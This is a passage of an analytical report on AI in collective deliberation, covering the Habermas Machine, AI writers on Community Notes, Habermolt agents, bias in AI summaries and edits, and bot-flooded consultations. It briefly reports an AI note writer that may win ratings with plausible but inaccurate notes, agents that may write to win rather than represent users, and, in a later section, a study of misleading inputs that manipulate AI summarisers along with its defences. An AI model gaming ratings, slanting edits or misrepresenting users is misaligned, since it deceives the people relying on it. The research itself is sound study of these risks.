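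Participants' own views moved towards the majority somewhat more often than towards the minority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%. In one set of groups, the share in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Another 372 people, who only read and rated each other's opinions, came no closer together, so drafting a common statement seems to have an effect that exposure to other views does not. That effect may not depend on AI, because groups also converged in rounds where they preferred the human mediator's text.

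Tessler and colleagues got similar results from 200 people recruited to mirror the UK population. The participants discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions, without expert testimony or any power to change policy. The experiments therefore don't show whether people would write their opinions honestly, or accept the machine's draft, if the result were binding.

### Whether agreement is the right target

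Suppose a forum of illustrators is split over AI images. Every member might endorse a statement that the forum values human creativity and expects people to be honest about their tools, but the moderators would still not know whether to delete the next AI image.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) summarises several critics who think the target itself is at fault. Volpe argues that Habermas never said deliberation should aim at consensus, and that a machine optimised for it may restrict people's freedom to speak for themselves. Palomo Hernández points out that the training data, the target and the voting rule, in which the participants had no say, all contain assumptions about what deliberation is for.

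Tessler and colleagues reply that common ground need not mean full agreement. A statement could say that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, which would give it an agenda for a later vote. This would be a good use of the machine, probably better than announcing a consensus. But DeepMind trained the system to write statements that people endorse, and people may endorse a pleasant generality more readily than a clear account of a disagreement. Zaghouani proposes that every draft include a line naming the conflicts it leaves unresolved.

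Statements are likely to become more general as groups grow. The experiments used groups of five, and Tessler and colleagues warn that maximising endorsement among thousands could produce short, bland statements. For 1,000 residents, they suggest 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would draft a statement for each table, combine these in groups of ten, and then combine the ten results into one. Residents could check the text at each level, which would be much easier than checking a single summary of 1,000 opinions.

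Small tables can also hide how common a view is. Suppose one person at each of 100 tables holds the same unusual view. If each table's statement leaves it out as one person's opinion, the view will disappear before anyone notices that 100 residents share it.

*Computation and Deliberation*, an article on the Communications of the ACM website, argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic participation. Tessler and colleagues accept that their private procedure does little to build trust between participants. This limitation matters more to a group whose members must work together for years than to one that needs a short text within days.

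### How Community Notes scores a note

Community Notes adds short, sourced comments to potentially misleading posts on the social network X. Volunteers propose notes and rate them as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if it scores well on a bridging rule. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have introduced or tested similar systems.

Polis sorts people into groups, but Community Notes places each rater on a scale of viewpoints, which it works out from their past ratings. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the formula at its core:

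Predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Here *μ* is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, *i*ᵤ is how generous this rater is compared with others, and *i*ₙ is the note's helpfulness score. The term *f*ᵤ is the rater's viewpoint, and *f*ₙ is the note's appeal to one end of the scale or the other. Software chooses the values that best fit the ratings.

Suppose that "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, that *μ* is 0.5, and that all raters are equally generous, so *i*ᵤ is 0. Half the possible viewpoints are at −1 and half at +1:

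| | Ratings from −1 | Ratings from +1 | Overall approval | Lean, *f*ₙ | Score, *i*ₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 900, all helpful | 100, none helpful | 90% | −0.5 | 0 |
| Note B | 500, 70% helpful | 500, 70% helpful | 70% | 0 | 0.2 |

Note A is more popular overall, but its lean explains all of its support. Note B gets the higher score because both sides like it. The real calculation also pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero, and a note needs about ten ratings before it can appear.

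### AI writers on X

Since September 2025 Community Notes has let AI systems propose notes, which only humans can rate. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, explain the arrangement from the inside, since they run the service. A new AI writer must first pass automatic checks on 50 trial notes. After that, its daily limit depends on its hit rate:

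Hit rate = (helpful notes − unhelpful notes) ÷ all notes

If raters find 15 of an AI writer's last 100 notes helpful and 5 unhelpful, and reach no verdict on the other 80, its hit rate is 10% and it can submit 50 notes a day. At 20%, it can submit 500. AI writers pick their subjects from lists of posts that users have questioned or asked for notes on.

The biggest AI writer belongs to the service itself. The Community Writer drafts notes with two versions of Grok, the company's language model. From 2 to 29 June 2026 it accounted for a large part of the system:

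| | Community Writer's share |
|---|---|
| Notes proposed | 41% |
| Notes that raters found helpful, which X then showed to everyone | 52% |
| Views of those notes | 55% |
| Ratings that volunteers gave | 22% |

Of the posts that got a helpful note, 42% had notes only from AI writers and 30% had notes only from humans. Miller and colleagues infer from the 42% that human contributors saw the AI's note, thought it helpful and decided not to write another. Some probably did, but others may never have seen the post, or may have stopped writing notes because an AI usually writes one first.

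Raters see only what is left after a long selection. The largest of the Community Writer's lists shows how long it is:

| Stage in June 2026 | Posts remaining |
|---|---|
| On the list | 682,889 |
| A model predicts that a note could succeed | 116,649 |
| The Community Writer drafts a note | 76,787 |
| It submits a note to raters | 8,981 |
| Raters find the note helpful | 946 |

Software made every cut except the last, and people judged notes on 1.3% of the listed posts. Most posts don't need a note, so it makes sense to cut the list steeply, and a post can return on a smaller list if more users ask about it. But the first filter discarded about a quarter of the listed posts on which people went on to write a helpful note. The list contained 73.4% of all the posts on which a human's note succeeded that month, and the filter reduced this to 55.8%. The discarded posts still got notes because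 people can write notes on any post, whether or not an AI has selected it.

The Community Writer can also delete its own notes once they have three ratings, if another model predicts with high confidence that they will fail. This saves volunteers from rating notes that are likely to fail, and partly explains why the system uses so few ratings. It also means that a note that needs ten ratings to succeed can be deleted because of a prediction based on three.

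### A test by outside researchers

Haiwen Li and Michiel Bakker at MIT built an AI writer and ran it on X for three months. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) compares the AI writer's 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings. Li and Bakker are outsiders to the service, but both had earlier argued for AI writers in a paper written with its staff.

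| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Reached "helpful" status | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Reached "not helpful" status | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |

The human notes succeeded more often, but they had a head start, because AI writers at the time could write about a post only after enough users had flagged it. Late notes get fewer ratings, and the formula gives lower scores to notes with few ratings. Li and Bakker therefore compared the scores that notes would have received from people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. The numbers that would have reached "helpful" status did not differ significantly.

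Individual ratings also favoured AI notes over human ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the AI notes' advantage was about 0.10 among neutral and left-leaning raters and 0.01 among right-leaning ones. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the ratings tied in 71% of comparisons and favoured the AI note in 54% of the rest. Raters more often said that the AI notes cited good sources and used neutral language.

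Raters also complained more often that the AI's notes weren't needed. This complaint appeared in 37% of critical ratings of AI notes and 26% of critical ratings of human notes, after averaging by post. The AI often mistook jokes, satire or opinions for factual claims, so its notes were sometimes unnecessary even though they were well written.

Miller and colleagues report better raw results for the Community Writer than for human writers, which seems to conflict with Li and Bakker's findings. Most of the difference could come from timing and selection. The Community Writer drew on much larger lists in June, which let it reach posts earlier, and it withdrew notes that were doing badly. Neither team checked whether the notes were true.

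### What human raters control

Li and colleagues, three of whom work on Community Notes, argue that people trust the notes because of who rates them, regardless of who writes them. On this view, humans stay in control as long as only humans rate the notes.

Ratings give people an important veto. If the Community Writer produced partisan notes, raters from the other side could keep them off the site, and its quota would shrink. Its models also learn from past ratings, so volunteers influence what the AI proposes later. But raters can choose only among the notes that have been written.

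Suppose someone posts that crime in a city has doubled, and an AI responds with a note that recorded crime rose by 10%. A fuller note would add that violent crime rose by 60%, and raters on both sides might prefer it. If nobody writes that note, raters can only choose between the AI's note and no note, and they will probably approve the AI's. Oregon's voters had a similarly limited choice, since they could accept or reject a school budget but not propose a better one.

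Volunteers who have earned the right to write Community Notes can add a rival note to any post, a safeguard that Oregon lacked. This right does more than the rating rule to keep the agenda open, but only if people use it. Li and colleagues worry that human writers will lose interest when machines produce competent notes in bulk. On posts where the Community Writer and someone else both proposed notes, the Community Writer had the first surviving note 60% of the time. Total output of helpful notes has grown by 86% since AI writers arrived, but this doesn't show how many notes people would have written without them.

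The bridging rule stops errors that appeal to only one side, but an error can still pass if raters on both sides find it plausible. Li and colleagues list persuasive but inaccurate notes as a risk, because an AI that learns to win high ratings may do so by writing notes that merely sound right.

The company also has a good deal of influence. It runs the largest AI writer, the lists of posts and the software that scores notes. Its writer uses the same public interface and quotas as anyone else's, and the company has published the code, so outsiders can check much of this. But there is little competition among AI writers. Of the 65 accounts that started the trial, only 19 remained active, and the company runs several accounts.

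X has also tried giving people a role in drafting. In February 2026 it introduced Collaborative Notes, in which Grok drafts a note, volunteers rate it and suggest changes, and Grok decides which changes to adopt. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) studied 19,146 versions of these notes. Grok adopted 38% of suggestions that criticised a source but only about 1% of those that expressed a value judgement. More than a fifth of all suggestions concerned Community Notes policy, such as whether the post needed a note, and Grok rarely acted on them.

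The revisions improved the notes, but only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached "helpful" status, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human ones. One likely reason is a shortage of raters, since half of the collaborative notes had five or fewer. Most people who rated the first version did not return to rate the second. About three quarters of the posts had no other note, so their subjects may also have attracted less interest.

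Volunteers can suggest changes to a collaborative note, but the AI decides which to make. Someone whose suggestion it rejects can still write a separate note, as a Debian developer who dislikes a draft can propose an alternative. Without that right, asking people for suggestions would give them little control over the options.

### Habermolt

On Habermolt, agents write the statements and choose among them. The platform had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents when Low and colleagues reported on it in May 2026. Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes. It then looks through open deliberations on a schedule the user sets, and joins those where it judges it knows the user well enough. There it writes an opinion on the user's behalf, ranks the candidate statements, and may add its own if an important position seems to be missing. The platform uses the Schulze method to pick the winner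 from the agents' rankings.

A new statement can arrive after many agents have already ranked the others. The platform then inserts it in the middle of each existing ranking, which favours the current winner. If most agents have the winner in the top half of their lists, it beats every new statement until agents revise their rankings. They can do so later, but Low and colleagues found only one ranking from each agent in each deliberation.

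The agents' opinions were also fairly similar. Low and colleagues scored the similarity of opinions within each deliberation, with 1 meaning that two texts have the same meaning. Opinions that agents wrote from their stored notes averaged 0.745, and those that followed an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. Only 33 opinions followed such an interview, so the size of the gap is uncertain. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions from stored notes began with the same phrase. The agents may have been giving their model's usual answer instead of their users' views.

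Interviews tell the agent more about the user's views, but they can also steer the user. In Low and Duys, *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, the platform's builders give the example of a ban on social media for under-15s. A parent will lean towards the ban if the agent first asks about children's mental health, but against it if the agent first asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online.

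### Ten ways to produce one statement

An agent that both writes and ranks statements has a conflict of interest, because it might write to win instead of representing its user. Low and colleagues therefore compared Habermolt's method with nine others on ten deliberations. Two AI models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, judged the resulting statements. To score representativeness, they took the point of view of each agent's user and compared each statement with a basic AI-written summary. A score above 0.50 means the statement usually did better than the summary. They also rated how actionable each statement was, from 1 for a pure principle to 5 for a drafted policy.

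| Method | Representative: OpenAI / Anthropic judge | Actionable: OpenAI / Anthropic judge |
|---|---|---|
| Habermolt: agents write and rank | 0.62 / 0.93 | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| One AI reads all opinions and writes a specific statement | 0.26 / 0.87 | 3.9 / 2.9 |
| One AI writes 15 varied statements and agents rank them | 0.24 / 0.36 | 2.3 / 1.8 |

Low and colleagues conclude that a group must trade representativeness against usefulness. Few people would object to "We should protect young people online", but a statement that names an agency, a fine and a deadline gives them three things to object to. The size of the trade-off depends heavily on which model judges the statements. OpenAI's model rated the specific statement far less representative of users than Habermolt's. Anthropic's model rated it only slightly less representative and almost twice as actionable. No users judged the statements,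 so it is hard to say which model was more accurate.

Low and colleagues suggest having an AI rewrite the winning statement to be more specific. This would be risky without a second vote, because the rewrite could add terms, such as a fine or a deadline, that were not in the statement the agents ranked.

The methods that separated writing from ranking did worse than Habermolt's, which surprised Low and colleagues. This result doesn't show that communities should let the same agents do both. In the separated method shown above, one AI wrote all 15 statements at once, with instructions to make them differ, while Habermolt's statements came from many agents over several weeks. A fairer test would keep the list of statements the same and change only who ranks it. Separation is also meant to protect a group against someone who wants a particular result, but these deliberations had so little at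 stake that few people had a reason to cheat.

### Users who never check

On Habermolt, agents both draft the options and choose among them, so users exercise control mainly by correcting their agents. Users can edit an agent's notes, opinions, rankings and statements at any time, and the platform then recalculates the winner. A weekly email shows each user the action their agent most likely got wrong. Yet of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent, only 8 had ever revised one.

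Some of the other 83 may have been satisfied. Low and Duys think that people don't bother to check an agent when the outcome doesn't affect their lives, which suggests that more people would check if a deliberation set their rent. Checking would also take more work as agents did more. When a user corrects an agent's notes, the agent applies the correction only to future discussions, so the user has to find and fix each mistaken opinion it gave in past ones.

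Habermolt can therefore declare a consensus on a statement that no user has read. A community could require its members to approve the statement before it took effect, but that would bring back the problem of low turnout.

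## How AI-drafted options and summaries become biased or are manipulated

A Habermolt user who never checks her agent won't notice if it leans the same way on every question. The bias may be an accident of training, the operator (whoever runs the system) may have introduced it deliberately, or another participant may have found a way to cause it. These causes can produce the same text, but they need different remedies. An operator will probably fix an accidental bias once someone points it out, but probably not one it chose.

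### What summaries leave out

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* tested how well AI summaries cover what people actually wrote. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) describes four stages:

1. For each of ten questions, on subjects such as tipping, tariffs and refugees, 300 Americans wrote an opinion. This gave 3,000 opinions.
2. Five AI models wrote 750 summaries of them.
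3. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion of their own and then rated a summary. They judged how well it represented their view, how informative and neutral it was, and whether policymakers should use it.
4. The researchers trained a small model to predict these ratings and used it to score summaries by 18 models.

Software also picked out the opinions with the most unusual content. Every model's summaries represented these less well than the rest, by an average of 0.036 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about 0.3 of a point on the human raters' five-point scale. For opinions picked at random, the gap was only 0.001. Changing models would not have helped much, because the gap was between 0.031 and 0.040 for all of them. In a separate test on tariffs, 1,000 people said whether they thought their view differed from most Americans'. For those who said yes, the gap reached 0.08 with some models.

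Some gap is unavoidable, because a short summary of 1,000 opinions has to leave something out. One unusual opinion came from a person who uses AI to help ferment kombucha, and a summary can omit that without treating anyone unfairly. Most of the people who felt they were in a minority were not the ones the software picked out. The results are good evidence that models drop unusual views, but they don't show that models drop more of them than a careful human would.

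The same work casts doubt on the popular shortcut of having one AI system grade another's summaries. When general-purpose models rated the summaries from the point of view of the same people, the correlation with those people's ratings never exceeded 0.4, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Even the model trained for the job reached only about 0.48. Ordinary disagreement between people may partly explain these low correlations, since only one person rated each item. They are still a reason to be cautious about results that rest on AI judges alone, including the comparison of ten methods on Habermolt.

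### Speakers in the middle

The order in which a model reads opinions can also affect its summary, though the evidence conflicts. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* lists order bias among its findings in the introduction, but its analysis of two models found no consistent effect. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) found a large effect. The researchers had five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates containing 1,242 speeches. Another model then extracted what each summary attributed to each speaker, and the researchers compared this with the original speech.

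Summaries by two Claude models represented early speakers best. Those by two small models, Gemma 3 and Phi-4, favoured late speakers and left out many in the middle. Speaking order affected GPT-5's summaries least. The two studies' results probably differ because the studies used different kinds of material. When hundreds of people comment on tariffs and a model skips one comment, someone else has usually made the same point. A debate summary has to report what each person argued, so skipping a speech leaves out that person's argument. A forum thread in which each member raises a different problem is more like the debate.

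Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not reduce the order effect. The models did better when they summarised each speech separately, under headings such as "position" and "proposal", and combined the results afterwards.

After this repair, Phi-4's summaries covered enough speakers for Cunningham and colleagues to compare parties, and they found that the summaries represented left-of-centre parties better. The Claude models had a similar lean. It came mainly from including more of what those parties said, and much less from misreporting their opponents. A reader who checked each sentence of a summary against the debate could therefore easily miss it. Claude's summaries were also less faithful to people who had not spoken English, even when the model worked from official translations, though the translations themselves may have caused some of that loss.

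### Edits that change an opinion

Many people write their own opinion and ask an AI system only to improve it. LinkedIn offered a button that did this for more than two years. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to turn human-written arguments into posts, or to improve human-written posts, while preserving the original meaning. The texts covered 13 contested topics. Software then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

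For example, the edits pushed texts towards gun control and against atheism. With one set of posts, a version of Gemma 3 moved posts on every topic except atheism towards "in favour". Those topics included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so part of the effect may be a tendency to make everything sound more positive. The main analysis counted only edits that stayed on the writer's side, because few people would publish a post that contradicted them. The bias therefore changed how strongly people seemed to hold a view, which is much easier for a writer to overlook than a reversal.

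A model's stated opinions poorly predict how it will slant the posts it edits. The correlation between the models' stated opinions and their edits was only 0.41. For example, the models spoke favourably of atheism when asked about it, but edited posts against it.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also worked out how small edits might add up in a network where people influence one another. Opinions run from 0 to 1, and in each round everyone updates theirs:

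New opinion = λ × starting opinion + (1 − λ) × average of what their contacts seem to think

Here λ is a person's stubbornness. The AI system changes what contacts seem to think, by pulling each opinion part of the way towards a fixed point. Suppose that the average starting opinion is 0.5, the fixed point is 0.8, and each edit covers a tenth of the distance. One round of edits would shift the average by 0.03. If everyone is equally stubborn and friends influence each other equally, the eventual shift in what people believe is:

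| Stubbornness, λ | Eventual shift in average opinion | Multiple of the one-off shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.019 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.057 | 1.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.142 | 4.7 |

The shift in opinion grows because people absorb the edited opinions of others, write new posts that reflect them, and have those edited too. Stubborn people mostly stop this growth. In simulations on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users, with 60% assumed to use AI edits, the shift was up to 8.9 times the bias from a single round of edits.

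These results come from simulated users, who are assumed to take edited posts at face value. Real readers who knew that everyone used the same tool might discount the enthusiasm it adds. The simulations also ran for 100 rounds, far more than most communities would have before a vote. Still, they give a reason to doubt that discussion will cancel out a small bias in a tool that everyone uses.

### Why one model's drafts are alike

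A language model draws each word from probabilities set by its training, so if a community asks one model for 16 options, all 16 come from the same probabilities. Suppose a forum needs a rule on AI images, and only one draft in 50 would propose letting each section of the forum decide. The chance that none of the 16 drafts contains this idea is 0.98^16, or about 72%. Sixteen members might miss it too, but members of another forum might think of it. If that forum asks the same model the same question instead, it also has about a 72% chance of missing the idea.

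Instructing a model to vary its drafts can help. Using another company's model can also help, though perhaps less than one would hope. Tsirtsis and colleagues found largely similar opinions and biases in models from five families, and suggest that companies train them on much the same internet text. This evidence is indirect because the researchers measured which way the models leaned, not how many different ideas the models produced.

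Options that people write themselves can also become more alike if the same chatbot polishes them. If one chatbot had polished all eight of Debian's rival texts, it might have softened the wording of the ban without changing what it proposed, and strengthened the wording of its rivals. Developers would have thought the wording showed the proposers' own conviction.

### What the operator decides

Operators make choices that control the agenda, even if they don't see them that way. X's "Explain this post" button prompts Grok to write three sentences of context on a post. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested the button's published instructions on 78 posts about abortion, half of them pro-choice and half pro-life, and collected 1,170 sentences. On pro-choice posts, 35% of the sentences supported the writer's view and 10% opposed it, while on pro-life posts, more than half supported it and 4% opposed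 it.

X's instructions contained four guidelines, so the researchers could remove one at a time and rerun the test. One guideline asked for truthful insights "challenging mainstream narratives". Without it, the bias was no longer statistically significant. The posts all dated from 2016 and concerned only abortion, so the test is weak evidence of how the button treats other disputes. It also doesn't show what X intended, since the company may have wanted a sceptical tone in general and never considered abortion.

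Instructions are probably the easiest of an operator's choices to examine. The others leave less for an outsider to work with:

| Choice | Effect on the agenda | How hard it is to detect from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model | One sentence can tilt every draft | Fairly easy if the operator publishes them and outsiders can run the model. Otherwise they may find the tilt but not its cause |
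| Training target | Defines a good option, for example as one that many people endorse | Hard. It takes many test cases and, ideally, a similar model with a different target |
| Filter | Removes options before members see them | Very hard unless the operator publishes what it removed |
| Ranking | Decides which options get readers | Manageable with the formula and the data, harder if each member sees a different list |

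A filter is hard to check for bias because the evidence is the material it removed. Outsiders know how many posts the Community Writer's first filter discards only because the company published the numbers. Members can sometimes test a filter by submitting proposals and watching whether they appear, but they need the right to submit proposals, and an operator could claim that any single rejection was a mistake. Even published instructions are limited evidence, because an operator can change them overnight or run different ones.

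Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that European Union law would help much against AI tools that slant their users' posts. They think such tools are probably legal, because the rules on serious risks from AI models and large platforms mostly concern false, illegal or discriminatory content.

### Fake responses

Participants can distort an agenda without access to the system behind it. In October 2023 the UK health department consulted the public on smoking and youth vaping, and received 118,756 responses. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) summarises a study by the public health researchers Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore, who report that the department attributed 90,835 of them, or 76%, to bots. Almost all of the bot responses answered only three questions and opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. If the department had counted them, at least three quarters of the answers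 on vapes would have opposed restrictions, whatever real people thought. *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’* (Bowthorpe, 2026) reports that the department excluded them from its analysis. The ban on disposable vapes went ahead.

The suspect responses contained only ticked boxes, which a simple script could have produced, although news outlets blamed AI. They were probably easy to catch because they had no written text, whereas a language model could have given each one a different personal story.

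Maani and Gilmore could not find out who sent the responses or check the department's method for identifying bots. Nothing suggests that the department misused this method, but a less honest body that can discard three quarters of the responses to its own consultation could use that power to exclude its critics.

Deciding which messages to discard is harder when they carry real people's names. In June 2025, the agency that regulates air quality around Los Angeles was considering rules to phase out gas appliances. It received more than 20,000 comments opposing them through CiviClick, which calls itself an AI-powered advocacy platform, according to a newspaper investigation that GovTech republished. Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules* reports that the board rejected the rules 7 to 5.

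The agency later contacted about 175 of the supposed senders. Planning Magazine reports that five replied, and three of them said they had not sent a comment. Five replies are far too few to estimate how many comments were fake, and the agency did not conclude that AI had written them. No one can say that the comments decided the vote, though it would have been tied if one member had changed sides.

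### Floods of text and proposals

Real people acting in good faith can cause a flood of AI-written messages. Kommersant's *The Guardian* (2026), a Russian report on the British newspaper's coverage, quotes a Labour Party caseworker who says that AI now helps write half the emails her office receives. A chatbot writes a complaint in seconds, and staff then spend far longer reading and answering it. Researchers have begun to call this "agentic flooding". Many of the senders presumably have a real grievance and could not have expressed it so well before, so it is hard to object to any one letter.

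A faction can keep proposals from reaching a vote by flooding the platform with its own, because each proposal then gets fewer readers. Suppose that 1,000 members each read 20 proposals at random, and a proposal needs 50 supporters to reach a vote. With 100 proposals on the platform, each gets about 200 readers and needs the support of a quarter of them. If one faction then adds 900 machine-written proposals, each proposal gets about 20 readers and falls short even if all of them support it. This blocks the faction's own proposals too, but the faction still gets the outcome it wants if it prefers the default.

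The platform could respond by having an AI system merge duplicates and remove weak proposals. This might well be the best option, but it gives the operator the kind of filter that is hardest for outsiders to check.

### Ballot initiatives written with AI

The political scientist David Altman argues that AI will make citizens' initiatives cheaper and more frequent, because it can draft laws, help organise campaigns and tailor messages to individual voters (*The AI Democracy Dilemma*, 2026). A case from California early in 2026 supports the point about drafting. *East Bay man scraps ballot measures due to pressure from OpenAI* (SFist, 2026) describes how Alexander Oldham, who had no campaign experience, wrote two measures to create state watchdogs for AI companies. He hired no lawyers and asked chatbots for help with the legal details. Both measures passed the state's initial review, and signature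 collection could begin.

Cheap drafting did not help Oldham collect signatures. According to a notice from the California Secretary of State, he had 180 days to collect 546,651 for one of the measures, or about 3,000 a day. Campaigns usually spend millions of dollars on collecting signatures. Oldham told Politico that he had only wanted to raise awareness, and he withdrew both measures in February, citing intimidation, mainly by OpenAI. The company had asked the state's campaign watchdog to investigate his connections, which included a stepsister at its rival Anthropic. Anthropic also opposed the measures and said it had nothing to do with them.

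Most online communities have no barrier like California's, and on many platforms anyone can post a proposal. The effort of writing a decent text has unintentionally limited the number of proposals on those platforms, and AI removes that limit. But AI also helps people with good ideas and poor drafting skills get those ideas on the agenda, so a community that raised its threshold for proposals would lose some of that benefit.

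### Inputs that mislead the summariser

A participant can also write a contribution to mislead the AI system rather than persuade other members. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, tested how much damage one such text can do. He took opinions from the British experiments with the Habermas Machine, on questions such as whether to raise the minimum wage, and replaced one opinion in each small group with a misleading text. Seven language models, none of them the one DeepMind had used, then wrote group statements with and without the misleading text. The analysis covered only cases where the original statement had matched the group's majority.

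Statements were easiest to change when the group had no clear majority. When the misleading text supported a policy, 79% of statements that had taken no clear side changed to agreement, compared with 58% of those that had disagreed. When it opposed the policy, 49% of the unclear statements changed to disagreement, compared with 35% of those that had agreed. This makes sense, because an evenly divided group gives the model no strong signal to follow. Manipulation therefore works best where the outcome is most in doubt, though a clear majority gives only partial protection.

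These figures probably overstate the effect of the deception itself. Each group had only three to six opinions, and the misleading text replaced a genuine one. An honest opposing opinion might also have changed some of the results.

Gudiño-Rosero then added defences one after another to a small model from Meta:

| Defences in use | Statements that changed position |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| Another AI model screens the opinions and deletes suspicious ones | 47.7% |
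| The same, and software reduces each opinion to a position and a list of reasons | 41.6% |
| The same, and extra training makes the model count the positions before it writes | 20.2% |

The screening model caught more than 99% of the misleading texts and flagged no genuine opinions, yet nearly half the statements still changed. Much of the remaining error must have come from elsewhere, most likely from a small model that was bad at working out what the majority thought. This would explain why training it to count helped most. Giving a model a calculator instead reduced the share of changed statements to 29.6%. Larger current models should count better, though better counting alone wouldn't fully protect them from misleading texts.

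Even when no misleading text was present, the defences changed the position of about 15% of statements. Reducing an opinion to a position and a few reasons can also remove what made it worth reading, such as a condition under which the writer would change sides.

### Clerks, chairs and moderators

People who draft options and summaries have most of the same weaknesses as AI. A tired clerk skims the middle of a long file, and a chair remembers friends' arguments better than opponents'. Neither study of AI summaries had people summarise the same material, so the studies can't show that AI does worse. The Habermas Machine covered minority views about as well as human mediators did.

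Official wording also causes disputes when people write it. Trevellyan (2026) reports in *Lawsuit over voter ID initiative language is a California tradition* that a group that supports voter ID accuses California's attorney general of changing the language of its ballot measure to mislead voters. The attorney general's office denies it. The group knows who is responsible for the wording and can ask a court to change it, but a forum member who thinks a chatbot's summary is unfair may not know whether to blame the model's maker, the platform or the moderator who wrote the instructions.

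However, an AI system is much easier to experiment on than the flying club's meeting, which nobody can rerun with a different agenda. Tsirtsis and colleagues removed one guideline, ran the same posts again and found what was causing the bias. But such experiments require access to the system, which its operator can refuse.

One AI model can also affect more groups than one human clerk. If a hundred forums each have their own clerk, the clerks will make different mistakes, some favouring one side and some the other. If all the forums use the same model, they may all get the same mistake, and its operator can steer them all with one change.

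A clerk who spent two minutes on each letter in a flood of 20,000 would need about 17 working weeks, while an AI system could summarise them all in a day. But the clerk would probably find a text written to mislead a machine odd, and might show it to a colleague. Gudiño-Rosero's results come from groups of at most six opinions, so we can't infer from them whether one such letter among 20,000 would have any effect, or how many such letters it would take.

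## Procedures that make an agenda harder to bias or capture

A community can't check every letter for hidden instructions or every model for bias, so most proposed remedies limit how much any one proposer, drafter or filter can change the list of options. Some remedies are backed by a mathematical proof, but the proof applies only to communities that meet its assumptions. Few have been tried in decisions with much at stake.

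### Proposers who give up their vote

Gersbach (2025), in *Propose or Vote*, makes people pay for the right to propose by giving up their vote:

1. Every member chooses either to propose or to vote.
2. If only one member proposes, the proposal takes effect without a vote.
3. If several propose, a draw picks two of their proposals, and the members who kept their votes choose between them. A coin settles a tie.
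4. If nobody proposes, the group adopts the favourite option of a member picked at random. If everybody proposes, it adopts one of the proposals at random.

Suppose five members want budgets of 10, 30, 50, 60 and 90, and anyone who proposes a budget gives up their vote. The member who wants 50 proposes it. If the member who wants 60 also made a proposal, the members at 10, 30 and 90 would choose between the two, and 50 would win 2–1. Anyone who proposes a budget away from the middle takes a vote from their own side. The member at 50 has no reason to withdraw, because the budget would then be chosen at random. If the member at 60 were the only proposer, the member at 50 could propose 50 and win. So only the median member proposes, and the group gets the Condorcet winner without voting.

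With an even number of members, two people share the middle. They can both propose, but Gersbach shows that a group can also get stuck with something worse. Take four members whose ideals are −4, −3, 3 and 4, and measure each member's loss by the square of the distance between her ideal and the result. The two extreme members propose −4 and 4. The moderates vote, one each way, and a coin decides. Three of the four members would prefer −3 to −4, and three would prefer 3 to 4, but nobody on the left can gain by changing course alone:

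| Member | Expected loss now | What she could do instead | Expected loss then |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 32 | Vote, which leaves 4 as the only proposal | 64 |
| −4 | 32 | Propose 2, the nearest option that could win | 36 |
| −3 | 25 | Propose something the member at 3 likes no better than 4 | At least 32.7 |
| −3 | 25 | Propose something above 2, which the member at 3 prefers to 4 | More than 33 |

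The same holds on the right. If both moderates proposed at once, each would expect to lose only 21.5, but neither can be sure the other will propose.

Gersbach's repair adds a machine voter with a randomly chosen ideal outcome whenever the number of members is even. He calls this machine an AI voter. He also makes the winner of each vote face the remaining proposals one by one. The machine never proposes, so the repair seems to need a further rule for cases where the machine's ideal falls in the middle. According to the revised paper, *Propose or Vote* (Gersbach, 2026), the good outcome is the only stable one whenever the number of members is odd.

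The procedure takes little of members' time, but their views must fall along a single line, and they must know where everyone stands on it so that the median member knows who she is. In a forum of 1,000 people, nobody would know everyone's position. Software could estimate these positions from members' posts, but whoever ran the software would then be choosing the proposer. Gersbach knows of no group that uses the full procedure, though parts of it exist. For example, delegates from US territories can introduce bills in the House of Representatives but can't vote on their final passage.

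### A new proposer for every round

The founder who got a forum to accept a rule nobody wanted made every proposal himself, and each proposal faced the winner of the previous round. *Voting with Random Proposers* (Gersbach and Valkanova, 2024) keeps this kind of voting but draws a new proposer by lot each round, and everyone knows the number of rounds in advance.

Suppose members' ideal budgets are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the default is 0, and there are two rounds. The first draw picks someone who wants 10. She could propose 10, which would beat 0. But the next proposer could pass anything between 10 and 90, because 90 is as far from the median of 50 as 10 is. If she proposes 50 instead, no later proposal can beat it.

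| Her proposal | Final budget | Average distance from her ideal | Average squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
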